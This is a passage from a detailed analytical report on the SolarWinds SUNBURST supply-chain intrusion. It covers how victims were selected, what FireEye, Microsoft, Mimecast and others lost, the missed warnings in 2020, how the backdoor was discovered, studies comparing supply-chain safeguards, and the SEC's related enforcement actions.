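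| Netresec | 25 January 2021 | 23 | Internal domain names of selected organisations in public logs |
| White House | 17 February 2021 | Nine agencies and about 100 companies | Entered organisations, by whatever route |
| SolarWinds | May 2021 | Fewer than 100 | Customers hacked through SUNBURST, estimated from a sample of DNS data |

Dividing 100 by 18,000 gives about 0.6%, or one organisation in 180. This ratio is the usual basis for calling the operation selective, but both numbers are uncertain.

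The figure of 18,000 customers overstates the number of working backdoors, since some customers never installed the update or ran it on servers with no internet access. Nobody has published the actual number, but if it was half of 18,000, the share selected would double to about 1.1%. That is still very small, so the argument for selectivity can hold even if 18,000 is far too high.

The figure of 100 is harder to interpret, because SolarWinds' estimate of how many organisations the attackers selected and the White House's count of how many they entered are both about that size. The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* reports that SolarWinds published its estimate to correct press stories that 18,000 customers had been hacked. The company described the customers in its estimate as the ones whose servers "communicated with the threat actor".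 That can only refer to the second channel, since Kaspersky ICS CERT had decoded nearly 2,000 domain names, far more than 100, from SUNBURST's first reports.

Many of the organisations in Neuberger's total did not run a backdoored version of Orion. Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told The Wall Street Journal that about 30% of the victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds. That figure covers both government and private victims, according to Axios' *The long tail of the SolarWinds breach* (2021). A CISA spokesperson was less specific, telling SecurityWeek that "significant numbers" had no direct connection. CISA was also investigating victims that ran Orion but showed no sign of having been breached through it.

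If the 30% applies to Neuberger's 109 agencies and companies, about 76 of them had a connection to SolarWinds. That fits "fewer than 100" and is about 0.4% of 18,000. The check is rough because Wales was describing the victims known in January and Neuberger those known in February.

The White House total also leaves out some victims. It counts only federal agencies and private companies, but the Council on Foreign Relations also lists the US court system and several state and local governments. Pima County and the Virginia agency, both on Netresec's list, would fall outside the White House total. Outsiders cannot check the overlap between that total and Netresec's list, because the government had not released the full list of agencies or named any companies when Fox reported the total.

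Official counts may also be too high. CISA told network owners to assume an intrusion if their backdoor had suddenly stopped communicating before 14 December 2020 without any action on their part. This was sensible advice for defenders, but a backdoor would also have stopped communicating if the operators had disabled it because the organisation didn't interest them. A count based on this rule would therefore include organisations the operators had rejected.

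Microsoft's figure is low because it was early and covered only Microsoft's customers. The company said at the time that the number was certain to grow.

The press figures are high at least partly because they count victims more loosely. According to Government Technology, Recorded Future had identified 198 victims, and three other people told Bloomberg there were at least 200. Their count included organisations where the hackers had only been "attempting to gain user credentials". The figure of 250 seems to have come from cloud providers' investigations and covers networks reached through several layers of suppliers, according to Industrial Cyber's *SolarWinds supply chain attack affects over 250 federal agencies, businesses*. Neuberger's total six weeks later was less than half that, and she did not explain the difference.

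Bloomberg's figure of more than 1,000 is the hardest to accept and too doubtful to use as evidence. It would mean the operators selected nearly 6% of the 18,000, more than ten times Netresec's estimate. Netresec complained that many published reports misdescribed the steps the operators took to select an organisation, and a misreading of those steps could have produced Bloomberg's figure.

The 0.6% also does not apply to organisations the operators entered by other routes, because they did not pick these from a list that SUNBURST had supplied. Where they guessed a password, they may have wanted that organisation in particular or taken whichever one had a weak password, and the totals don't show which.

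### Sectors and countries

Exposed organisations were a fairly ordinary cross-section of large computer users. Kaspersky ICS CERT could attribute nearly 2,000 of the decoded domain names, of which 32.4% belonged to industrial organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Fifth of Sunburst Backdoor Victims from Manufacturing Industry* puts manufacturing at 18.11% of the whole list, utilities at 3.24% and construction at 3.03%. Computer Weekly adds transport and logistics at 2.97% and oil and gas at 1.35%.

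Kaspersky's team found exposed industrial organisations among the company's customers in 16 countries and territories, including Benin, Djibouti, Indonesia, Iran and Russia itself. The team had no evidence that the operators had gone further in any of these organisations.

Microsoft listed about 40 organisations that the operators pursued. About 80% were in the United States, and the rest were in Canada, Mexico, Belgium, Spain, the United Kingdom, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Nearly half of the 40 were in information technology, including software and IT services firms, according to CFO. The list also included government agencies and non-governmental organisations.

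Part of this contrast may come from how the lists were made, because Microsoft could see only its own customers. Some of the American share must also reflect where Orion was installed, since Microsoft's map of exposed customers showed the United States as especially vulnerable. Kaspersky published a breakdown only for industry, so there is no way to calculate how over-represented technology firms were among the organisations the operators picked.

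If the operators had picked at random, about seven of the 22 organisations on Netresec's list would have been industrial. Only Chevron, Logitech and the window maker have names that clearly suggest industry, and the window maker was probably a mistake. Kaspersky ICS CERT also found "several" industrial victims on the list, so the operators did not avoid the sector altogether. The comparison is rough and the sample small, but the list fits a preference for technology firms and public bodies over industrial firms.

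Neuberger's account supports the part about technology. She said many of the compromised companies were technology firms, including some whose products could be used to launch further intrusions. She said this was a particular reason to expect more victims.

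## What the selected technology firms lost, and what that opened

Neuberger expected more victims because technology firms have products, credentials and code that can give intruders access to other organizations' networks, whereas a ministry that loses its files loses mostly its own secrets. Intruders can tamper with a firm's product, as they did with Orion. If the firm stores passwords or certificates so that its service can log in to customers' systems, whoever copies them may be able to log in too. Source code takes longer to exploit, but intruders may find a flaw in it that nobody has reported, or passwords that programmers left there by mistake.

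At the briefing on 17 February 2021, Neuberger said "the scale of potential access far exceeded the number of known compromises", according to Route Fifty's *White House plans executive action in response to massive breach* (2021). MeriTalk connects this remark to the 18,000 downloads. Neuberger named no companies, so evidence of what the technology firms lost comes mainly from the firms themselves.

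### FireEye's testing tools

FireEye installed the backdoor with an ordinary Orion update, as Smith explained in *Strengthening the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), his written testimony to the Senate committee. The intruders stole testing tools from the firm's red team, the staff who attack clients' networks with permission. DW reported that the intruders had mainly looked for information about FireEye's government customers, and that the firm had so far seen no sign of stolen customer data.

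Information about FireEye's government customers was probably more valuable to the intruders than the company's red-team tools. Those tools mimic methods that known attackers use, so an intelligence service able to build SUNBURST would have gained little from them, except perhaps a way to disguise its work as someone else's. Files on government clients might have shown which weaknesses FireEye had found in their networks, or what it knew about Russian hackers. Outsiders don't know which of those files the intruders opened.

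FireEye could not tell whether the thieves meant to use the tools or publish them. SiliconANGLE (2020) reported that FireEye released more than 300 countermeasures so that other companies could detect or block the tools. The tools were then much less useful against any network that applied the countermeasures.

The operators had tailored only the later tools, but Mandia's announcement on 8 December gave a different impression. Boing Boing's *Hacked FireEye discloses breach and theft of internal hacking tools* (2020) quotes him as saying that the attackers had tailored their abilities "specifically to target and attack FireEye". He did not mention Orion, so a reader would have pictured an operation built around one company. A victim that sees only its own intrusion is badly placed to judge how the operators chose it.

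### Source code at Microsoft

On 31 December 2020 Microsoft disclosed that intruders had used one internal account to view source code in several repositories. The account had no permission to change anything. Seven weeks later, in its final update, Microsoft (2021) added that the intruders had downloaded some of the code from small parts of Azure (its cloud platform), Intune (which manages companies' phones and laptops) and Exchange (its email server). The Azure code included components for security and identity.

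In nearly all the repositories, the intruders opened only a few files, which they found by searching. Their search terms suggested that they were looking for passwords and keys that would work elsewhere. Microsoft forbids programmers to store these in code, and it found no live production credentials when it checked the repositories, including old versions. It also found no evidence that the intruders had reached customer data or the systems that run its services, or that they had used its network to attack anyone else.

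Microsoft did not think the copying did much harm. All its employees can read its source code, so it already plans for attackers who know the code. This is a reasonable way to design software, but a foreign intelligence service studies stolen code for different reasons than an employee does. These operators had a particular use for identity code. iTnews' *SolarWinds hackers studied Microsoft authentication, email source code* points out that customer authentication was one of the main weak points they exploited.

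Smith called the campaign "an identity attack" at its core, because the operators stole or forged what they needed to log in as legitimate users. In about 15% of the cases Microsoft identified, they forged SAML tokens, which cloud services use to identify users. In the rest, they obtained credentials in other ways. Code showing how Microsoft checks these tokens would plausibly have helped them, although no published investigation has traced a later attack to it.

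If Netresec was right about the network called "wctc.msft", the operators had opened a second channel into Microsoft by late June 2020, five months before the first known viewing of source code in late November. They may have spent those months elsewhere in the network or on other victims, or they may have viewed source code earlier without leaving a trace. They kept trying to get back in until early January 2021, about three weeks after the operation became public. By then they had little secrecy left to protect, and they evidently still wanted what those accounts could reach.

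### Mimecast's certificate

Mimecast, which filters and archives companies' email, is the clearest case of a selected firm that led the operators to its customers. Mimecast (2021) reported that the operators entered through SUNBURST and reached a small number of Windows servers in its production environment, the part of its network that serves customers.

At Mimecast, the attackers obtained a certificate. Some Mimecast products have to connect to a customer's email in Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office suite, so the customer set up its account to trust a certificate issued by Mimecast. Anyone with the certificate and its secret key could then connect as Mimecast, without an employee's password or access to the customer's own network.

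Microsoft noticed connections that used the certificate but came from internet addresses outside Mimecast's range, and warned the company in January 2021. The operators had connected to the accounts of "a low single-digit number" of customers. Mimecast's chief executive, Peter Bauer, told investors the number was "five or so", according to TechTarget.

Mimecast had said in January that about a tenth of its customers used this kind of connection, which would be several thousand organisations. The operators therefore seem to have been as selective with the certificate as they had been with SUNBURST, although Microsoft's warning may have stopped them before they had finished. The count also depends on how Microsoft detected the connections, because any made from Mimecast's own servers would have come from addresses that looked normal.

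The operators took or may have taken several other things from Mimecast:

- Encrypted passwords that American and British customers had stored so that Mimecast could connect to their mail servers and user directories. Mimecast knew of no case in which anyone had decrypted or misused them, but it advised these customers to reset them.
- Email addresses, contact details and other passwords in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse.
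- Some source code, which Mimecast thought too incomplete to build or run any part of its service.

Mimecast found no evidence that the operators had read customers' archived email, changed its source code or tampered with its builds. The finding about the builds matters most, because tampering with them could have repeated the Orion operation on a new set of customers. It is also fairly well supported, since Mimecast examined all the software it had given customers to install and Mandiant specialists helped with the investigation.

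### Failed attempts and test machines

Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls and other security products, reported a failed intrusion. The operators tried to download Cobalt Strike onto one of its Orion servers, but the company's own product, Cortex XDR, blocked the download, and its staff isolated the server. The company thought this was a one-off incident until 13 December (Palo Alto Networks, 2020).

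The attempt to deliver Cobalt Strike to Palo Alto Networks supports Netresec's inclusion of the company among the selected organisations, because the operators used SUNBURST for this only after opening the second channel. Outsiders cannot verify the company's claim that the operators got no further. It described the attempt while recommending its products to customers, and dated it only as "recently". But a security company gains nothing by admitting that it caught one of the operators' tools and failed to recognise the larger operation, so at least that part is believable.

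Cisco, Qualys and Fidelis, which are also on Netresec's list, reported no thefts. Cisco found the backdoor in a few laboratories and on some employees' computers. Qualys and Fidelis each said they had installed Orion only to test it, on machines kept separate from their main networks. Check Point, another security firm, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the access it found reached only a limited testing environment, according to TipRanks' *Check Point provided certain information to SEC related to SolarWinds hack*.

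Four technology firms thus said that at least some of the affected machines were in laboratories or test environments. This explanation suits the firms, but it is also to be expected, because security companies often test other companies' products. If these accounts are right, the operators sometimes picked an organisation for its well-known name and reached a computer that held little of value. They had apparently made a similar mistake with the window maker. The number of technology firms they selected therefore overstates how much useful access they gained.

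### Malwarebytes and entry without Orion

Malwarebytes, which makes antivirus software, did not use Orion. On 15 December 2020 Microsoft warned the company about suspicious activity in its Office 365 account, which held its email. Malwarebytes (2021) found that the intruders had taken over a dormant email-protection product that still had permission to read the company's email. They added their own certificate to the product's account and logged in with the matching key. They could then request emails through the interface Microsoft provides for other programs.

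Malwarebytes said the attackers obtained only "a limited subset of internal company emails". Because the same attackers had tampered with Orion, the company also checked its source code and its build and delivery processes, and reverse-engineered its finished software. It found no sign of intrusion in any of them.

Malwarebytes did not explain how the intruders got the administrator's rights they needed to attach the certificate. It cited CISA's findings on password guessing but did not say that the intruders had guessed its own passwords. Smith testified that every attack Microsoft had identified began on a server on an organisation's own premises, but Malwarebytes found no intrusion on its premises. Both statements could be true if the intruders began at another company with rights over the Malwarebytes account, such as a reseller. Otherwise, Malwarebytes missed the first step or Smith's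 statement was too broad.

CrowdStrike had a similar experience. It said in December 2020 that someone had tried to read its email through the account of a reseller that managed its Microsoft licences. The attempt failed. Smith thought the operators might have used up to a dozen ways into victims' networks over the year. One was password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. He also believed they had exploited other suppliers whose compromise nobody had yet discovered or made public.

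The operators tried to read email at Malwarebytes and CrowdStrike even though they had not found either company through SUNBURST's reports. This suggests that they specifically wanted security companies' email, perhaps to find out what the companies knew about them. The evidence is limited because no one knows whether they sought out Malwarebytes, and an intruder inside a reseller may try every customer it finds.

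### Use of the access against customers

Of the firms discussed here, only Mimecast has reported that the operators successfully used access stolen from it against its customers. Microsoft found no sign that its systems were used to attack customers, and neither Microsoft nor FireEye reported that the operators had altered its products. Neuberger's warning therefore came true at one named company, on a small scale, in the months around the disclosure.

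There may have been others. Smith told the senators that some companies, which he did not name, knew their customers had been compromised and had not said so publicly. An intruder using a supplier's genuine credentials can also be very hard to tell apart from the supplier, and Microsoft could see such logins only on its own cloud.

The SVR continued to reach targets through their suppliers. In May 2021 its hackers got into an account that the US Agency for International Development used to send bulk email through a marketing company, Constant Contact. They sent deceptive messages to about 3,000 addresses at more than 150 organisations. The next month Microsoft disclosed that the hackers had infected one of its customer support agents' computers and used basic account information from it to prepare attacks on some of the company's customers.

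The hackers' campaign against IT resellers is the best evidence that they deliberately sought access to other firms' customers. Resellers often keep administrator rights over the cloud accounts they set up, so a single stolen login can give access to many customers' networks. Microsoft reported in October 2021 that it had warned more than 140 resellers and service providers since May, and believed that the hackers had got into as many as 14. In one case, the hackers went through four providers to reach a single target.

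Following one target through four companies takes patience, but the wider campaign was conspicuous. Between July and mid-October 2021, Microsoft told 609 customers about nearly 23,000 attacks by the group, only a few per cent of which succeeded. The hackers relied on deceptive emails and guessed passwords, which took little effort. They were evidently willing to take less care than they had with Orion when an easier method might work.

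The SVR also returned to exploiting build systems, as it had at SolarWinds. In December 2023 American, British and Polish agencies reported that since September the SVR had been exploiting a flaw in TeamCity, which software companies use to manage their builds. An intruder with that access could alter a program before the company signed it. The agencies had no sign that the SVR had done so, and the victims they knew of seemed to be targets of opportunity.

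In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that the same group had stolen corporate email from its senior executives and from staff in departments such as security and legal affairs. The attack began in late November 2023 with password spraying against an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication. Microsoft found that the hackers were at first looking for information about themselves, which supports the idea that they value security companies' email for the same reason.

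In March Microsoft reported that the hackers had used information from the stolen email to enter some of its source code repositories and internal systems, and that they were trying to use passwords and keys that customers had emailed to Microsoft. The hackers had also copied correspondence between Microsoft and some federal agencies, and the next month CISA published an emergency order telling those agencies to work out what the messages contained and reset any exposed credentials. Microsoft had found no evidence of a break-in to the systems it hosts for customers, but its correspondence with them had become a possible way into their networks.

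Hewlett Packard Enterprise disclosed that the same group had stolen from its email, in the same month as Microsoft's disclosure. In June 2024 TeamViewer, whose software lets people control computers remotely, attributed an intrusion into its office network to the group and said the hackers had not reached its product or its customers' data. In August 2025 Amazon reported disrupting another of the group's campaigns, in which hacked websites redirected some visitors to pages that tricked them into approving access to their Microsoft accounts. That method exploits websites the victims trust but doesn't require access to a vendor's product.

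### How far to trust the firms' accounts

A firm's admission that it lost something is good evidence, because admissions are costly. FireEye's shares fell 8% in after-hours trading on the day of its announcement, according to DW. Denials are weaker evidence, because "we found no evidence" can mean that nothing happened, that the logs no longer existed, or that the intruders had erased the traces of their activity, which these operators were good at doing.

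The companies also tended to report more damage over time. Microsoft said in December that the intruders had viewed source code, and in February that they had downloaded it. Mimecast first reported a misused certificate, then that customers' encrypted passwords had been exposed, and later that the intruders had set up more ways into the same servers and taken source code. Both companies were probably reporting what they knew at each stage. A firm that never revised an early statement may just have stopped investigating.

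In October 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what American-listed companies tell investors, penalised four victims of the campaign. It found that each had negligently played down its intrusion (*SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, reposted by the blogger Dissent, 2024).

| Company | Penalty | What the SEC found |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys (IT services) | $4 million | Described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew of two related intrusions in which gigabytes of data had left its network |
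| Avaya (business communications) | $1 million | Mentioned access to a "limited number" of emails and left out at least 145 files in its cloud storage |
| Check Point (security products) | $995,000 | Knew of the intrusion but described intrusions and their risks in generic terms |
| Mimecast (email security) | $990,000 | Left out what kind of code the operators had taken and how many encrypted credentials they had accessed |

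The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. Avaya told CRN (*Unisys, Check Point, Mimecast, Avaya Fined By SEC Over SolarWinds-Related Breaches*) that it was pleased to have resolved the matter and that the SEC had recognised its cooperation. Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented because they thought the agency was second-guessing the victims of an attack over details that would not have mattered to investors.

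Mimecast's March 2021 report was among the fullest that any victim published. It said the stolen code came from "a limited number" of repositories. According to the SEC's order, the operators had taken at least half of the source code in three areas, including the code that authenticated Mimecast's products to Microsoft 365. They had also accessed a database of encrypted credentials for about 31,000 customers. Whether these details mattered to investors is a legal question, but they matter a good deal for judging what the operators gained. Mimecast's statement was accurate, but a reader would have imagined a much smaller loss. Because even one of the more open victims left that impression, the brief statements from other firms deserve less weight.

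The known victims are also a skewed sample, partly because Microsoft could see only its own customers. By February 2021 it had notified 60 of them, half of them information and communication technology companies, and Smith testified that Microsoft had discovered each intrusion before the victim did. But Microsoft could detect the operators only when they moved from a victim's own network to its cloud services, so it would have missed any intrusion that stayed on the victim's premises. Smith warned that concentrating on the identified victims would distort any analysis. Technology companies adopted cloud services early, so some of their large share may be due to this limit on what Microsoft could detect.

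No government or company has published a full inventory of what the operators took. Nobody outside the operation knows what they learned about FireEye's government clients, which emails they read at Malwarebytes, what was in the gigabytes of data they took from Unisys, or whether they decrypted the credentials from Mimecast. Copying data leaves the original in place, so a victim with incomplete logs may never find out what it lost.

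## How the intrusion was missed, how it was found, and which safeguards would have mattered

At least three organisations noticed unusual activity on an Orion server in 2020 before FireEye did. Each handled its own incident without learning about the others, and the operation stayed secret until December.

### Three missed warnings

In late May 2020 the US Justice Department noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial copy of Orion. Wired reported that the server was communicating with an outside system the department did not recognise (cited in Bruce Schneier, *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*). The office involved was almost certainly the department's US Trustee Program, which oversees bankruptcy cases. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) names the program as one of two customers that reported suspicious Orion activity to SolarWinds in 2020.

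Most of what outsiders know about SolarWinds' response comes from the SEC's *Complaint* (2023) against the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown. The SEC later dropped the case, so no court tested the allegations at trial. The internal emails and messages the SEC quoted are better evidence than the conclusions it drew from them.

In June the agency told SolarWinds that Orion was trying to contact unknown websites and asked it to investigate. A member of the engineering team told Brown the activity had left them "spooked". Brown thought that either an attacker was already inside the agency's network or someone was studying Orion for use "in larger attacks". He does not seem to have considered that SolarWinds had shipped the malicious code.

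SolarWinds' engineers could not find a vulnerability in their code, according to a press summary quoted by ReversingLabs. They may have looked only in the repository, where the code was clean. To find the backdoor, they would have had to take apart the finished program they were sending to customers, and it is not publicly known whether they tried. The Justice Department bought Orion in August, so the episode probably did not alarm it much.

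According to the same press summary, Mandiant and Microsoft also came across the intrusion at that time. Mandiant then belonged to FireEye, so FireEye had probably come close to discovering the backdoor six months before it did.

The next warning came in early July, when the security firm Volexity encountered the same intruders at an American think tank for the third time. It had already removed them twice, the second time after they used a stolen key to get into the email system. Steven Adair, Volexity's founder, told NPR that his team traced the new activity and "thought it might be related to a bad update with SolarWinds". They were right, but Adair felt he had too little evidence to contact SolarWinds or the government. His team made sure the intruders were gone and did not pursue the matter further.

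If Adair had called SolarWinds, the company would have heard his suspicion about an update at about the time Brown was puzzling over the agency's report. The think tank is also good evidence of deliberate targeting, because the operators had entered it by other routes before they used Orion and so did not just pick its name from SUNBURST's reports.

Palo Alto Networks' Orion server looked up the backdoor's control domain on 29 September. The company thinks the operators probably marked the server for further intrusion at that point. Its security product blocked a download six days later, on 5 October, and the company then asked SolarWinds for help.

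SolarWinds' staff quickly connected the breach to the agency's. An internal email of 14 October described the two as similar, and the security team noted that in both, the same Orion component had downloaded malicious files from the internet. On a call on 5 November, Palo Alto Networks asked whether SolarWinds had ever seen Orion behave like this. According to the SEC, a SolarWinds employee said it had not, and messaged a colleague during the call, "Well I just lied." SolarWinds' staff blamed a known problem that the customer had not patched. Palo Alto Networks replied by email that this looked like an "unknown vulnerability" and urged SolarWinds to treat it as an outside attack.

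Ramakrishna, SolarWinds' chief executive, gave NPR an account more favorable to the company. He said the two companies' security teams had worked on the problem together for three months and closed the ticket because neither could identify a supply-chain attack. The work could not have lasted that long, because only about ten weeks passed between the blocked download and the public disclosure. His account also omits the agency's earlier report. If SolarWinds had answered truthfully on 5 November, an experienced security company would have known that the fault probably lay in the product, and it might then have examined Orion closely.

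### Why nobody joined the pieces

Volexity had the best guess about the cause but had seen only one case. The Justice Department had noticed odd traffic that SolarWinds could not explain. Palo Alto Networks had blocked a download and received a false answer from SolarWinds. Only SolarWinds is known to have had two reports, and its staff saw the resemblance but did not conclude that the company had been breached.

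The two strange Orion reports were easy to mistake for routine problems because the staff were dealing with so many others. In the first half of 2020, at least nine companies that ran other SolarWinds products for their own clients suffered attacks, some with ransomware. The attackers had the right passwords at the first attempt, and SolarWinds could not find out how they had got them. Spies rarely use ransomware, so someone else was probably behind at least some of these attacks. Brown also described large numbers of failed logins and attempts to knock the company's websites offline. The inquiry into the agency's report found "numerous" ordinary flaws in Orion, and engineers complained that they would need years to fix them all.

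Government monitoring also missed the intrusion. Christopher Krebs, who had run CISA, told NPR that Einstein, the system protecting civilian federal networks, recognises only known threats. It also does not examine software updates. The National Security Agency looks for attacks being prepared on foreign networks, but the operators had rented servers inside the United States from Amazon and GoDaddy.

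The operators may have known about some of these inquiries. The SEC alleged that between December 2019 and December 2020 they copied about 7 million emails from more than 70 SolarWinds employees, including security staff. They removed SUNBURST from the build environment in June 2020, the month the agency complained. They may have had enough targets or been taking a general precaution, but they may also have read that a customer had noticed. No investigator has published evidence for this last explanation, and the order of events in June is unclear.

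### How FireEye traced its own breach to Orion

FireEye began to uncover the intrusion when a member of its security team noticed that an employee seemed to have registered two phones on the network, and called to ask about the second. The employee knew nothing about it, so someone else had registered it, Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, told NPR.

A second phone was a small anomaly that a busy security team could easily have dismissed. Mandia took it seriously after an early briefing because some details reminded him of Russian intrusions he had investigated for the US Air Force in the 1990s. He called a board meeting the same day.

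Over several weeks, the investigators established that an intruder was in the network and had stolen FireEye's testing tools. The company called in the FBI. The investigators then traced the intruder's likely entry point to the Orion server. They had no sign of a flaw that an outsider could have exploited, so they decompiled the Orion software, turning the finished program back into nearly readable code. According to the SEC, they found the malicious code within days.

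FireEye called SolarWinds on Saturday 12 December and shared the decompiled code. Brown linked it at once to the reports from the agency and Palo Alto Networks, and later testified that no further analysis "was necessary". Before the call, SolarWinds' staff had the two cases and knew which Orion component had behaved strangely. They had only needed to look inside the program they had shipped. Reporters had the story by the time FireEye called, and Mandia thought he had about a day before it broke.

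FireEye found the intrusion partly by luck. The intruders needed a phone registration to look genuine, and one person at the company checked it. If she had not, FireEye might have found them some other way, but most other victims had found nothing.

### Whether selectivity delayed discovery

In all four organisations that noticed something, the operators had gone beyond SUNBURST's automatic reports. The malicious downloads show that the agency had been selected, as Palo Alto Networks had. The operators had entered the networks of the think tank and FireEye. In the thousands of exposed organisations that the operators left alone, SUNBURST sent its lookups for months and nobody is known to have raised an alarm. Most of the operators' risk of detection came from the few networks where they did more.

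The chance of discovery could depend heavily on the number of victims. One of about 100 selected organisations, FireEye, traced its intrusion to the backdoor. As a rough calculation, if each selected organisation had a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* organisations would find the backdoor is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 18% for 20 organisations, 63% for 100 and more than 99.9% for 1,000. The 1% is very uncertain because it comes from a single success, but the chance of discovery rises steeply with the number of victims for any similar figure.

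The true effect was probably larger. The operators could not have kept their tools and servers as carefully separate across 1,000 networks. SolarWinds would also have found ten similar support queries harder to explain away than two.

However, the operators' choice of victims made discovery more likely. Two of the four organisations that noticed something were security companies, which have the staff and the motive to investigate a small oddity. If the operators had cared only about staying hidden, they would have ordered the backdoor to shut down at FireEye. They evidently thought that what FireEye knew was worth the risk, and they lost the operation as a result.

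### Testing the safeguards

A good way to test a safeguard is to follow the backdoor from SolarWinds' build server to a customer's network. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2026) does this in a study of 75 security incidents. A trust boundary is a point where something passes between systems with different security rules. The paper identifies four in the SolarWinds case: the intruders' entry to the build server, the finished program's move into distribution, its delivery to customers, and the backdoor's messages from the customer to the operators.

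Kim and colleagues argue that the existing checks at each boundary worked correctly but established too little. A valid password did not prove that a SolarWinds developer was using it, and a valid signature did not prove that the program matched its source code. They write this as Φ(A) ⊭ R(A), meaning that what a check establishes about an item A, Φ(A), does not imply what the receiver needs to be true of it, R(A).

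Signature checks take place when a customer downloads or installs an update. Every copy of SUNBURST passed them because the attackers tampered with the software before SolarWinds signed it, so a stricter check would not have caught it either. Kim and colleagues point out that the customer was only repeating a test that had already been insufficient at SolarWinds.

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, so a customer could check them against known problems before installing an update. SUNBURST would have passed this check because the operators hid it inside one of SolarWinds' own files and added no outside component that would have looked out of place. Kim and colleagues suggest such lists only as an extra layer of defence. The lists are more useful after a problem becomes public, when customers need to find out whether they have the affected code, but Orion's customers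 already knew they had Orion.

**Reproducible builds** would probably have stopped the backdoor before SolarWinds signed it. The vendor sets up its build so that the same source code always produces an identical program, and then has a separate machine or organisation build it again. An independent build from SolarWinds' clean repository would have produced a different file, and SolarWinds would have seen from the mismatch that something was wrong. The same check would probably have exposed the attackers' harmless test code in autumn 2019, months before the first backdoored release.

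The second machine must be fully separate, though, because the intruders had been in the development environment for months and might have infected two build servers as easily as one. If they had altered the repository instead, both builds would have contained the backdoor and matched. Customers could not have compared builds themselves because Orion's source code is not public.

**Signed records of how software was built** apply at the same step. The build system records which source code and tools it used, and signs the record so that others can check it. Kim and colleagues recommend a record that ties the finished program to its source, and conclude that this would have stopped the attack before the program was signed. That depends on how the system makes the record. A record that listed only the version in the repository would have described clean code, and the compromised server could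 still have signed it. The recording tool would have had to run somewhere the intruders could not reach and capture the files the build tool actually read. Intruders would find it harder to defeat an independent rebuild of the program.

**Limits on outgoing traffic** work on the customer's side, after the backdoor is installed. If an Orion server can contact only a short list of approved addresses, the backdoor cannot reach its operators. The Internal Revenue Service's server, which had no internet connection, was the extreme case. Kim and colleagues treat such limits as a separate safeguard that would have been needed even if SolarWinds had secured everything on its side.

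A firewall alone might not have been enough. SUNBURST sent its first reports as DNS lookups, which an organisation's own DNS system passes on even for machines that cannot reach the internet directly, so the operators could still have learned the victim's name and selected it. But they needed a web connection for the second channel, and a firewall that blocked it would have prevented them from entering through Orion. Operators who anticipated this could have sent their traffic through SolarWinds' own servers, which customers would have had to allow. These firewall restrictions also would not have protected victims whom the operators entered by other routes.

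**Narrower privileges** would have helped at both SolarWinds and its customers. A customer's Orion server with fewer powerful accounts would have given the intruders less to steal, but SUNBURST would still have installed itself, sent its reports and given them a foothold. Customers can only reduce these privileges, because Orion needs some of them to work.

The SEC alleged that the intruders at SolarWinds used several accounts with administrator rights, moved between the office network and the development environment, and switched off antivirus software. Tighter limits on access might have kept them away from the build server, or might only have slowed down a group willing to spend thirteen months on the operation.

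An independent rebuild is the strongest of these measures for the vendor, and limiting outgoing traffic is the strongest that customers could have taken themselves. Both judgements benefit from hindsight. Kim and colleagues worked from published investigations of the attack and acknowledge that they have not tested their method on a system still being designed.

### What the 2025 mapping study found

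Hamer, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Chain*, asked which of the safeguards that governments and industry recommend would have helped against real attacks. They compared SolarWinds with Log4j and XZ Utils. Log4j is a free logging library in which an accidental flaw exposed thousands of organisations. XZ Utils is a free compression tool whose volunteer maintainer shared the job with someone who then added a backdoor.

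The researchers read 106 reports on the SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils cases, extracted 529 separate attacker actions, and matched them to MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. The SolarWinds attackers used 94 techniques, compared with 34 in the Log4j case and 35 in the XZ Utils case. Only 12 techniques appeared in all three.

They then linked the techniques to 73 safeguards from ten published frameworks. To decide which safeguard worked against which technique, they used four methods:

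- following existing cross-references between frameworks;
- asking a language model;
- adapting MITRE's own advice;
- collecting recommendations from the reports.

They kept the 235 links that at least three methods agreed on. A safeguard's score was the number of attacks it helped against multiplied by the number of techniques it countered.

Role-based access control, which gives each account only the permissions its job requires, ranked first with 90 points, followed by system monitoring with 87 and boundary protection, such as firewalls, with 75. Watching for changes to settings came fourth, with only 33. The ranking therefore supports narrower privileges and limits on outgoing traffic. Neither reproducible builds nor signed build records were in the top ten.

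The apparent disagreement with Kim and colleagues, who consider the build the most important place for a control, comes mostly from the scoring. A safeguard earned points for every technique it countered, and the operators used many techniques after entering a network. A check that stopped the backdoor at the build would have prevented most of those techniques at customers reached through Orion, but it earned points for only a few. Hamer and colleagues leave the effectiveness of each safeguard to later research. Their ranking is a better guide to general security than to stopping SUNBURST with the least effort.

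The same scoring is why SLSA, a framework for protecting builds, did poorly. SLSA included only 8% of the safeguards the study found relevant to SolarWinds. The US government's secure software development framework included 51%, but none of the five ranked highest. The best single framework, NIST's guide to supply-chain risk, included 68%, and all ten frameworks together included 92%.

Three useful safeguards were missing from every framework:

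- Support for open-source projects, with money or staff. This matters for Log4j and XZ Utils, but Orion was a commercial product.
- Automatic scanning of the environments where companies develop, build, test and run software. A scanner on the build server might have found SUNSPOT. It would have had to recognise a program that nobody had seen before, and to keep running if the intruders tried to switch it off.
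- Partnerships for sharing information during an incident. This gap fits the missed warnings of 2020 best, since Volexity, the Justice Department and Palo Alto Networks each held a piece that the others needed.

Hamer and colleagues also wanted the frameworks to recommend installing updates in stages, starting with a few machines. Staged installation limited the damage from the XZ Utils backdoor because a developer found it within weeks. It would have done little against SUNBURST, which went undetected for about nine months after release. An organisation that tested the update for a month would most likely have found nothing and installed it everywhere.

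### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown for fraud, alleging that they had overstated the company's security and hidden known weaknesses from investors. This was the agency's first cybersecurity case against an individual head of security, according to *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025).

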